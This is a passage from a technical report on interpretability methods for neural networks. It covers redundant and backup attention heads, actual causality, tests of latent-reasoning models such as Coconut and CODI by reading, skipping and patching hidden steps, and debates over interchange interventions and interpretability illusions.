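A component can have a clear effect when removed and still do nothing that another component couldn't do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measure this directly. They remove attention head i, multiply the output of another head j in the same layer by whatever factor best restores the network's original output, and calculate

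S(i → j) = 1 − D(i replaced by j) / D(i removed)

D is the distance between the altered output probabilities and the original ones. If removing a head produces a D of 0.010 and a rescaled substitute reduces it to 0.004, then S is 0.6, meaning the substitute has undone 60% of the damage. A head with S near 1 affects the output but is not needed as long as its substitute is available.

In an image classifier, choosing the best substitute and the best factor for each image undid 37% of the damage on average. The right choice depended heavily on the image. Each head had five candidate substitutes, and the one that was most often the best was best on only 31% of images. Sometimes one head can stand in for another but not the other way round.

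Heads with similar weights, outputs or attention patterns were no better at substituting for each other than dissimilar heads. A standard estimate of a head's importance correlated only weakly with how well it worked as a substitute (rank correlation 0.24). So neither similarity nor estimated importance is a good predictor of which heads can be removed with little damage.

Larger models seem to have more substitutes. Average recovery by each head's best substitute rose from 0.27 in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.44 in one with 14 billion. Part of this increase comes from having more heads to choose from. When Chen and colleagues allowed only two candidates per head, recovery rose less, from 0.16 to 0.27.

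As with the channels that Safaai and colleagues rebuilt, these figures show what another head *could* supply with a researcher's help. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small increase their contribution without that help.

A network that can compensate for losing either of two heads may not be able to compensate for losing both, because both may rely on the same substitute. Chen and colleagues tested every set of three, six or nine heads in the last layer of a classifier with 12 heads per layer. Keeping only the three heads that best preserved the original output gave 81.5% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the intact network. Keeping the three with the highest importance scores gave 80.6% and changed the output probabilities more than twice as much. Importance scores favour heads with large individual effects, even when those heads duplicate one another.

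### Which component is responsible?

If the name movers write "Mary" but the backup heads could have done it, which of them is responsible for the answer? McGrath and colleagues raise this question about the Hydra effect and suggest approaching it with the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind.

In its standard example, which *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) credits to the philosopher David Lewis, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Still, most people would say that Suzy broke it.

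The definition of a cause in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives the same answer. X is a cause of an outcome if changing X would prevent the outcome while some set of other variables is held at its actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Taking away Billy's throw would not save the bottle, whichever variables we held at their actual values, so his throw was not a cause.

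*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies the same definition to a refused loan. Changing the applicant's gender does not change the decision if a later check runs again with the new gender. If the check keeps its original result, the change reverses the decision, so gender counts as a cause of the refusal under the definition.

One test removes a component from a neural network while holding others at their original outputs. This test is preferable when the question is what produced a given answer. If two components are each enough to produce the answer, changing either one alone never prevents it, whatever else is held fixed. Changing both does, so the test identifies the pair as the cause.

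However, the definition concerns whether an outcome would have occurred, and the margin can shrink without changing the answer. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers while holding the eight backup heads at their original outputs leaves an average margin of about 2.29 − 0.57 = 1.72, which still favours "Mary". On these figures, the name movers are a cause of the margin being as large as it was. To show that they caused the answer itself, a researcher would have to find other components that could be held at their original outputs so that removing the name movers changed the answer.

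Someone who wants to *stop* the model from giving the answer has to remove the backup heads as well as the name movers. The backup heads contributed only 0.57 to the original margin, but removing the name movers alone raises that to 1.68.

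## What do the three tests say about hidden reasoning steps?

Language models usually solve multi-step problems better when they write out their reasoning before answering. Writing is slow because the whole network has to run once for every token, so some researchers have trained models to do the intermediate steps in vectors instead of words. Experimenters can read, skip or replace these hidden steps, much as they can with layers, and they have reached very different conclusions about what the steps do.

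### Coconut and CODI

When an ordinary language model writes, it turns its final activation at one position into a token, and that token becomes the input at the next position. Coconut leaves out the token. If h(k) is the final activation at hidden step k, the input at the next position is simply

x(k+1) = h(k)

The vector can contain more than a single word, such as several possible next steps at once. After a fixed number of hidden steps (six in most of the models below), a special token marks the end of the reasoning and the model writes its answer. CODI does the same, except that a small trained network transforms each vector before it becomes an input.

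The two methods differ more in training. A Coconut model first learns to write out its reasoning, and training then replaces the written steps with hidden ones in stages. A CODI model learns to solve problems in words and in vectors at the same time, and training pushes the activations at the start of the answer to be similar in the two modes. Neither method specifies what each hidden step should contain.

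Each hidden step has its own position, which makes all three tests easy to run. Most studies read the steps with the logit lens, which serves as a linear probe that needs no training. An experimenter can skip the steps by inserting the end marker right after the question, or replace a step by overwriting it with a vector from another question. Skipping the steps leaves every layer in place and the whole question available, so the model may still be able to work out the answer without them.

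### Two tasks and the control models

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of test on Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small, and repeated them on Llama-3.2-1B. They trained a separate model for each of two tasks, graph problems from ProsQA and arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Each ProsQA problem lists statements of the form "every A is a B", and the solver has to follow a chain of these links to work out which category something belongs to.

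One control model has the same extra positions and staged training as Coconut, but fills those positions with pause tokens. These are learned vectors that don't depend on the question, so no step feeds its output into the next. A second control keeps Coconut's feedback but takes 30% of its training updates from a stage other than the current one. For the reading tests, Aswal and colleagues also used an ordinary GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning.

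### Signs of search and of a scratchpad

Coconut's developers had reported signs that it solves graph problems by breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. To check, Aswal and colleagues stopped the model after k hidden steps, made it continue from the word "Every", and compared the probabilities of the categories k links from the start. In a search, the probability should first spread over several candidates and then concentrate on those that lead to the answer. Coconut showed this pattern, but so did the control with pause tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the most probable candidate was a correct one:

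| Hidden steps | Coconut | Pause tokens | Coconut, perturbed curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% |

The pattern is poor evidence that the feedback carries out a search, because the pause-token model follows Coconut's curve without any feedback, and the model with the perturbed curriculum shows the opposite trend even though it has feedback. The measure also has weaknesses. Only 182 problems are deep enough for the last row, compared with 461 for the first, so part of the rise may come from the change in problems. The ordinary GPT-2, which solves 2.4% of the problems, ranked a correct candidate first 81.3% of the time before any hidden steps, although it gave the candidates a combined probability of only 7%.

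On arithmetic problems, CODI's developers found intermediate results in the hidden steps and compared the steps to a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues also found intermediate results there. In the GPT-2 version of CODI, the logit lens showed an intermediate result from the worked solution 70–75% of the time at every other position, and less than 1% of the time at the positions in between. But Coconut and the GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning showed the same alternation more weakly. Averaged over all positions, intermediate results appeared more often in the pause-token model (62%) than in CODI (42%).

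Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the first position shows the first result, the second position the second result, and so on. In CODI the match rate fell from 64% at the first position to 3% at the fifth. They take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad, which seems too strong a conclusion. If each calculation takes up two positions, as the alternation suggests, the second result belongs at the third position and would be a mismatch under this measure.

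The controls show that these patterns can appear without the feedback or CODI's training method. The patterns could still be part of a real calculation, because the pause-token model, unlike an untrained network, learned from the same worked solutions and may calculate at its extra positions. The Llama models provide better evidence against relying on readability. The Llama model with the perturbed curriculum had the highest arithmetic accuracy of any model with hidden steps, 51.7%, but intermediate results appeared at only 9% of its positions, compared with 31% in ordinary Llama.

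### Answering without the steps

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the hidden steps and measured accuracy again, with these results for the GPT-2 models:

| Model | Graph problems, with steps | Without | Arithmetic, with steps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, perturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
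| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that Coconut and CODI do just as well without their hidden steps on the graph problems in ProsQA and on a second set of logic problems. When they trained single models to answer with or without the steps, Coconut did no better with them on either set, and CODI's two scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Their GPT-2 version of Coconut solved 98.0% of the graph problems, compared with 76.0% for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. Only Coconut had learned from worked solutions, so its advantage seems to come from the training data rather than from hidden reasoning.

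Arithmetic is different. Removing the hidden steps lowers Coconut's score from 35.7% to 7.7%, but this drop probably overstates how much the steps compute. By the end of its training, Coconut always has hidden steps before its answer, so some of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost computation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2, which always answers immediately, scored 16.8%, about twice Coconut's score without the steps.

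In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues avoided this problem by training a Llama version of CODI to answer directly as well as with hidden steps. It scored 36.7% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 41.6% with hidden steps, a difference of about 5 points. Aswal and colleagues trained a CODI model of the same size, and it lost 21 points without its hidden steps. The two models differ in other ways, but much of the larger loss may come from a lack of training in answering directly.

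The model with the perturbed curriculum did better at arithmetic without its hidden steps. One possible reason is that its training kept returning to earlier stages, in which the model writes out some of its reasoning. Without the hidden steps, it may go back to writing out reasoning. The Llama version's accuracy instead fell slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%.

### Patching the steps into another question

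For the third test, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one question, then on a second question with a different answer, and copied activations from the first run into the second. If D is the average distance between a run's output probabilities and those of the original run, the share of the original output that a patch restores is

restored = 1 − D(with the patch) / D(without the patch)

Judging by the average distances in the paper's appendix, patching all the question's positions restored about 90% of Coconut's output on graph problems, while patching all the hidden steps restored about 7%, no more than patching the marker at the end of the steps. On arithmetic, patching all the hidden steps restored about 69% in Coconut and 48% in CODI, even though the rest of the run still came from the wrong question. Patching a single step restored less than patching all of them.

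| Test | Graph problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Signs of search, but also in a control without feedback | Intermediate results, but also in controls |
| Skipping | Coconut and CODI lose nothing | Coconut and CODI lose a lot |
| Patching all the steps | Restores almost nothing | Restores much of the output |

The skip test shows that Coconut doesn't need to search the graph in its hidden steps to solve graph problems, although reading the steps alone might suggest that it does search there. The model could still be compensating, using the steps when they are present and the question when they are not. The patching result makes this less likely, because steps from one question had so little effect when placed beside another. It doesn't rule out compensation, because a step might contain something like a pointer to the second category in the list, which would be useless beside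 a different list.

On arithmetic, reading the steps suggests what they might contain, the skip test shows that the trained models do badly without them, and patching shows that they carry enough information to pull the output towards the original answer. The model with the perturbed curriculum shows why the last two tests are both worth running. Its accuracy rises when the steps are removed, but patching them restores about 64% of its output, so the steps still influence its answers.

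Aswal and colleagues also identified the directions in the hidden steps to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Removing these directions, about 127 out of 768 on average, lowered Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing equally many random directions lowered it only to 34.6%. On graph problems, the same removal changed nothing, but multiplying the activation's component in the sensitive directions by 100 changed 34% of Coconut's answers, compared with 1% for random directions. They conclude that a model's use of hidden steps is a matter of degree. The arithmetic result supports this better than the graph result, because a hundredfold increase is far outside anything that happens in an ordinary run. The graph result shows only that later computation can respond to the hidden steps, not that it normally does.

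### Intermediate values in particular steps

None of these tests shows that the readable numbers themselves influence the answer. Cywinski and colleagues tested this directly in their CODI model. They wrote 20 templates for word problems with two intermediate values. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The logit lens showed the first value at the third hidden step and the second at the fifth.

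Cywinski and colleagues then replaced one of these steps with an average vector from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value and fell noticeably if it differed. When they replaced the fifth step with the average vector for a different value, the model gave the answer that followed from that value much more often than it did after a random replacement. By this report's definition, the model uses the stored value. It still did not give that answer very often, which they attribute to the unchanged question.

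In another experiment, they averaged out the numbers in the question, and the model almost never answered correctly. Putting the original hidden steps back raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points; accuracy on intact questions was 55%. Steps averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values helped just as much, while steps with different values did not help at all. So the steps seem to help here because of the intermediate values they contain, rather than anything else about the original problem.

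These results come from one small model and problems with a fixed structure, and longer chains may give different results. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that hidden-step models encode the intermediate states of multi-step tasks with fewer than three hops.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched models' hidden steps for whole solutions to ordinary GSM8K problems. They took the ten most probable tokens at each step and checked whether every result in a worked solution appeared there, after the numbers needed to calculate it. Depending on the model, they found a complete solution for up to 65–93% of correct answers, and less often for wrong ones. They take this as a sign that the models often follow the expected solution. The link with correct answers is better evidence than readability alone, but easy problems could produce both readable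 steps and correct answers.

### Early steps and middle steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and describe the early hidden steps as "causal hubs" that largely control the answer. Their own figures make this hard to accept:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the steps | 10.7% |
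| Keep only the first step | 8.7% |
| Turn an early step towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early step in the direction that makes the right answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Use the hidden steps from another question | 2.5% |

Almost nine in ten answers stay the same without any hidden steps, and keeping the first step adds only 2 percentage points. The two edits have larger effects, but Chang and colleagues chose the directions of the edits to influence the answer. Without a random edit of the same size for comparison, it's hard to know how much the effects depend on those directions. Even if they do, the result shows that an early step is a good place to steer the model, which doesn't mean that the step's usual content decides the answer.

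They also claim that hidden steps carry a plan that can transfer to another question. But replacing the whole sequence of hidden steps changed only 2.5% of answers, and the shift favoured the other question's answer in 48.3% of cases, which looks no better than chance. Replacing written reasoning, by comparison, changed 95% of answers.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one hidden step at a time to zero and recomputed the later steps. Their models ranged from GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% of answers or more in several of the models, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it mostly changed less than 10%. The step with the largest effect varied, and in several cases it was in the middle of the sequence rather than near the start. Fewer answers changed in larger models, which may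 partly explain why removing every step had so little effect in the models Chang and colleagues studied.

Li and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each step and decoded an answer. They counted a problem as solved if the model had been right after *any* step so far. On the everyday questions, the share of problems solved levelled off after the first few steps, while on arithmetic it often kept rising until the sixth. This share can never fall, and a model that merely changed its guesses would also make it rise, so the difference between the tasks is more informative than the shape of either curve.

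Another of their experiments gives a reason to patch the steps together. They changed one step and measured how this shifted the answer decoded from each later step. In written reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next one, but in hidden reasoning the influence often jumped over several steps. In Coconut, it frequently went from an early step straight to the last. A later step may therefore already contain what an earlier one supplied, so replacing only one of them can understate how much information the sequence contains.

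### Steps with the wrong content

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped hidden steps between questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A Coconut version of Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with each question's own steps and 61.0% with steps from other questions. When the same model wrote out its reasoning, swapping the written text lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The pattern was similar in three other models, whose Coconut versions lost at most 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's hidden steps are placeholders and that it only appears to reason.

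The result is convincing for these models on this exam, but their training makes it risky to generalize further. Zhang and colleagues trained them on PrOntoQA, the second set of logic problems that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used, where hidden-step models rarely need any of their steps. The training therefore did little to encourage the models to store useful information in the steps, and it didn't teach them to use the steps for exam questions. The exchange also changed between 8% and 23% of Coconut's answers, so the steps may have some influence even if they don't make the answers more accurate.

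Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model that uses four hidden steps to choose a chess move. Kshirsagar measured how often the move was legal in 100 positions, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good moves):

| What replaced the four hidden steps | Legal moves, before | Legal moves, after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary run) | 48% | 58% |
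| One fixed vector for every position | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48% | 60% |
| Steps removed | 44% | 57% |
| Steps removed, padding in their place | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the hidden steps with a fixed vector does no harm, although the vector contains nothing about the board. Replacing them with zeros makes performance collapse, which must therefore be due to the zeros themselves, since the model never encountered them in training. If Kshirsagar had only tried zeros, the hidden steps would have looked essential. Kshirsagar argues that training with hidden steps improves the model's weights, and that the model hardly uses the steps when it chooses a move.

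This is consistent with the arithmetic results, because the chess model can also compute in its written explanation. Its hidden steps replace only two of the explanation's five sections, and it still writes the other three before it moves. The measure is also undemanding. The model matched a chess engine's best move about 10% of the time, roughly the rate expected from random legal moves, so there was little sign of deeper calculation for the hidden steps to support.

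### How far the differences explain the conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Hidden steps matter most in arithmetic, where a small model has to calculate values that the question doesn't contain. They matter little on ProsQA or MMLU, where the models can evidently get their answers from the question and their weights. Li and colleagues found the same contrast between arithmetic and everyday questions using a single method, so differences between research groups can't be the only cause.

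Training also affects the test results. Cywinski and colleagues found clear intermediate values in a CODI model that was learning to write out arithmetic at the same time, and suggest that this may have led it to reason similarly in its hidden steps. Models that trained on logic problems or kept most of their explanation in words had less need to do so. The 5-point and 21-point losses on GSM8K suggest that skip test results in particular depend on whether a model has practised answering directly.

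The choice of intervention explains some of the remaining differences between the results. Replacing hidden steps with zeros can break a model even if it ignores what those steps contain, so the rates that Li and colleagues report may be too high. Editing the steps along a chosen direction, as Chang and colleagues do, can change answers that the original steps did not determine. Cywinski and colleagues avoid both difficulties by replacing steps with averages from problems that have the same or a different intermediate value, so their evidence that a model uses the content of its hidden steps is the strongest.

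The results for the Llama version of Coconut are still hard to explain. On arithmetic problems, intermediate results appeared at 72.5% of its hidden positions, more than in any other model that Aswal and colleagues tested. Skipping the steps lowered its accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but patching them into another question restored only about 20% of its output. The model may need those positions to be filled without using their content, or it may use the steps only in combination with their own question. Replacing a question's steps with those from a problem with different intermediate values would help to distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should fall only if the model uses the steps' content.

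## Do causal interventions make the other two tests unnecessary?

Cywinski and colleagues produced the clearest evidence about hidden steps by replacing one stored value with another and checking whether the answer changed to match. When an experiment like that succeeds, probing or skipping the same step may seem unnecessary. In the main argument for this view, Geiger and colleagues say that probes cannot measure causal properties, because a probe detects a correlation between an activation and a property whether or not the network uses it. They propose instead the interchange intervention, a patch whose result the researcher predicts from an explicit hypothesis, and argue that it establishes both what information an activation carries and what the network does with it.

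### Interchange interventions on a network that adds

The earlier example of a network that adds x + y + z was an interchange intervention. It tested whether a location L holds x + y by replacing L's value with the one from a second run and comparing the network's answer with the one the hypothesis predicts. A full test repeats this for many pairs of inputs, each time running the network on one (the base input) with L's value copied from its run on the other (the source input).

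The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer. If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs, all of which a computer could test. For a language model, researchers have to test a sample instead.

A single pair can't identify what L holds. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input, for which the network normally answers 6. The table shows how the answer would change under different assumptions about L:

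| What the output takes from L | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (9, 0, 6) | Source (4, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| x | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| z | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the first source alone, we couldn't distinguish a location that supplies x from one that supplies z. The three sources together separate all five possibilities. A probe could only show which of these numbers it can predict from L, and it might predict several of them.

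Geiger and colleagues built an adding network with two idle units, one of which holds x + y. When the network runs on an input that sums to 6, copying in that unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 6) leaves the answer at 6. Copying in the value of the only unit that reaches the output, which holds x + y + z, changes the answer to 15. So the network adds correctly without following the hypothesised steps.

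They also trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes for the relation between two matching words, such as the subject nouns, scored close to 100% at almost every position. The probes' accuracy therefore showed little about where BERT kept the information it used.

Researchers who favour interchange interventions still use probes. The parts of a hypothesis can be matched to the parts of a network in an enormous number of ways, and the Stanford AI Lab post describes using probes to find likely matches. The probes suggest where to intervene, and the results of the intervention determine whether a match is accepted.

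### Causes that single interventions miss

Removing one signal has no effect when either is enough, and restoring one has no effect when the output needs both, as the earlier examples with signals P and Q showed. In some designs, neither removing nor restoring a single signal changes the output, even though the network uses that signal.

The table shows which signals an experimenter would find by removing them one at a time from a working run, or by restoring them one at a time to a run in which all are missing:

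| What the output needs | Found by removing one | Found by restoring one |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q | Neither | Both |
| P and Q | Both | Neither |
| (P and Q) or R | None | R only |
| (P or Q) and R | R only | None |

Running both tests is enough for the first two designs but not for the last two. In the third design, P and Q together form a complete route to the output, but neither test detects them. Removing P has no effect because R is still there, and restoring P has no effect because Q is still missing. To detect them, the experimenter would have to change two signals at once, for example by removing both P and R.

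GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, so testing combinations soon takes a lot of compute. A probe can shorten the list by finding the heads that carry a signal about the right answer, even if changing one of them alone has no effect. It will also pick out heads with copies of the signal that the network doesn't use, which joint interventions can then rule out. But it will miss a backup that carries no such signal until another component fails.

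### Patches that open a dormant route

A patch can also have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Since a layer carries many features at once, researchers often patch a single direction instead of the whole activation. If h is the original activation, h′ is the source activation and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

This patch gives the activation the source's value along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work through a route the network doesn't normally use.

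Their toy network has three hidden units, but two numbers are enough to show the problem. Suppose a component writes h = (y, 0), where the label y is +1 or −1. Nothing later reads the first entry. Later layers do read the second entry, but it is 0 for every input. The label reaches the output by a separate route, and the answer is the sign of

y + 2 × (second entry of h)

In ordinary runs this is just y, so the answer is always right. Now we take an input with y = +1 and patch from one with y = −1, so that h = (1, 0) and h′ = (−1, 0):

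| What we patch | Patched activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (−1, 0) | 1 | Unchanged |
| The first entry | (−1, 0) | 1 | Unchanged |
| The second entry | (1, 0) | 1 | Unchanged |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 | Flips |

The first entry differs between the two inputs, so their activations also differ along the diagonal. A patch along the diagonal copies this difference by changing both entries, and later layers read the second. The resulting activation is (0, −1), which no ordinary input produces.

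An experimenter who tried only the diagonal would see every answer flip as predicted. Patching from an input with the same label would change nothing, so that check wouldn't expose the problem either. The experimenter might well conclude that the network gets the label from this component, even though the component contributes nothing in an ordinary run.

A researcher is unlikely to pick such a direction by accident, but a search can find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for a direction along which patching best produces the predicted outputs, and this objective does not exclude dormant routes.

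Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2 Small on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The researchers used DAS to search for the signal in two places between these groups of heads, the hidden activation of layer 8's MLP and the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

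| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the next step is its output matrix, and for the residual stream it is the name movers. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as we would expect if the direction carries the signal. In the MLP, patching one direction removes almost half of the lead, but patching the whole activation slightly increases it. Wang and colleagues had already found at the component level that this MLP contributes little to the task, which was a reason to doubt the one-direction patch.

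MLPs can contain many such directions. This MLP has 3,072 hidden numbers but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later in the network. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. New test sentences didn't expose the problem, even though they used different names, objects, places and templates from those in the search.

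Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit facts at many layers, and the same mechanism may explain why. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction in an MLP's hidden activation. When they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output, the intervention almost stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that did not store the fact.

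### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how a network works, which interpretability methods ought to discover. They also think the MLP result is too weak to count as a success for DAS, because the patch changed the model's answer to the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. Their earlier study of the language model Alpaca found interchange accuracies of around 85%, even on inputs unlike those used in the search.

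Makelov and colleagues argue that the change in the lead is a better measure because several components usually contribute to an answer, so a patch to one of them can matter without changing the answer. That seems right, but it also means that the MLP result is an example of a misleading partial effect and doesn't show that DAS would produce a misleading result with high interchange accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also question the test for an illusion. In the three-unit toy network, h = (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. Patching that unit from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives 5, the correct output. Removing the part of the third unit's direction that the output ignores leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives only 1.8, so by this measure the test would reject the right direction.

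The result depends on leaving that vector shorter than 1, the length the patch formula requires. After we rescale it, the answer is 5 again. But the illusory direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

In GPT-2, patching the whole activation is more convincing than patching one direction. One could also say that the MLP contains two signals about the position of the names, which normally cancel out, and that patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept this as an equivalent description, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. On either description, the MLP as a whole does not supply the signal in an ordinary run.

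### Hypotheses that fit any network

DAS intervenes on directions, but an interchange intervention can use any reversible transformation of the activation. A researcher transforms the activation, replaces some of the resulting numbers with those from another input, and reverses the transformation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under the paper's assumptions any hypothesis that solves the task matches any network that solves it, so the test can't distinguish between such hypotheses.

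The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer. The network also needs enough room to hold the hypothesis's variables in the right order. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough transformation can then identify the input from the activation, compute what the hypothesis predicts after a swap, and produce an activation that makes the network output that prediction. Probes of unlimited complexity have the same weakness.

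The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model solves the two-name task by checking which name comes first. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With their most complex transformation, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect at every stage of training. With linear transformations, it rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

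Allowing only linear transformations rules out the worst cases, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. In the earlier example h = (s, s·y), where s is a random sign, no patch along a single direction can reliably reverse the label, although swapping the whole vector does. Sutter and colleagues also found that interchange accuracy with linear transformations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even these transformations may partly learn the task themselves.

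Another reply is to test the transformation on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear transformation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, which suggests that it had learned about particular names. Intervening on held-out inputs therefore works well for detecting this kind of overfitting, but it works poorly for detecting dormant routes, because the MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on new names and templates.

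A learned intervention needs much the same controls as a probe: a limit on complexity, new test data and a comparison with the same search run on networks with random weights. Researchers also need to patch the whole component to check for a dormant route.

### Many explanations for one network

Even with strict limits, several hypotheses can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could examine every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

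They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They then searched the network for matches to two hypotheses about the intermediate steps and found 159 with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each hypothesis.

One activation can have two interpretations. If a unit computes x + y from two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "x or y" if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and "x and y" if it is between 1 and 2. The unit's values fit both descriptions equally well, so only the way later units respond could favour one of them.

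When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number.

XOR allows unusually many competing explanations because, apart from noise, it has only four inputs, so interventions have few ways to distinguish between hypotheses. The drop with more gates suggests that richer tasks rule out more explanations. Some of the matches may also not conflict in any important way, since a network that passes a value through two layers does hold it in both. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

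Other tests can help choose between these circuits. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient, but 85 circuits can't all be necessary in the same way. Removing each one from the full network would show which ones the network can do without, although backup components could compensate for the loss. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, and they discuss a framework that requires confirmation by several criteria.

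### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers have long debated what makes an internal state a representation of something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three widely accepted criteria and turns them into experiments. A set of activations represents a property for a given task if:

- the activations carry information about the property;
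- the network uses that information to perform the task;
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation and leaves room for philosophers to develop them in different ways.

The test for information is whether a probe succeeds on new examples. The test for use is an ablation, which must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The network's output must then get worse in the way we would expect from losing that property.

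Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If ablating grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using number. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time, its output has changed, but number can't be the reason.

The third criterion helps explain mistakes. If BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, one possible reason is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher changes the activation so that probes identify the word as a noun, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activation misrepresented the word.

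On this account, interventions can't replace probes, because the experiments that test for use and misrepresentation rely on probes. Without a probe, the researcher couldn't check that an ablation removed information about number and kept information about other properties, or that a correction moved "waltzes" towards the right part of speech. A skip test is relevant to use but can't isolate one property.

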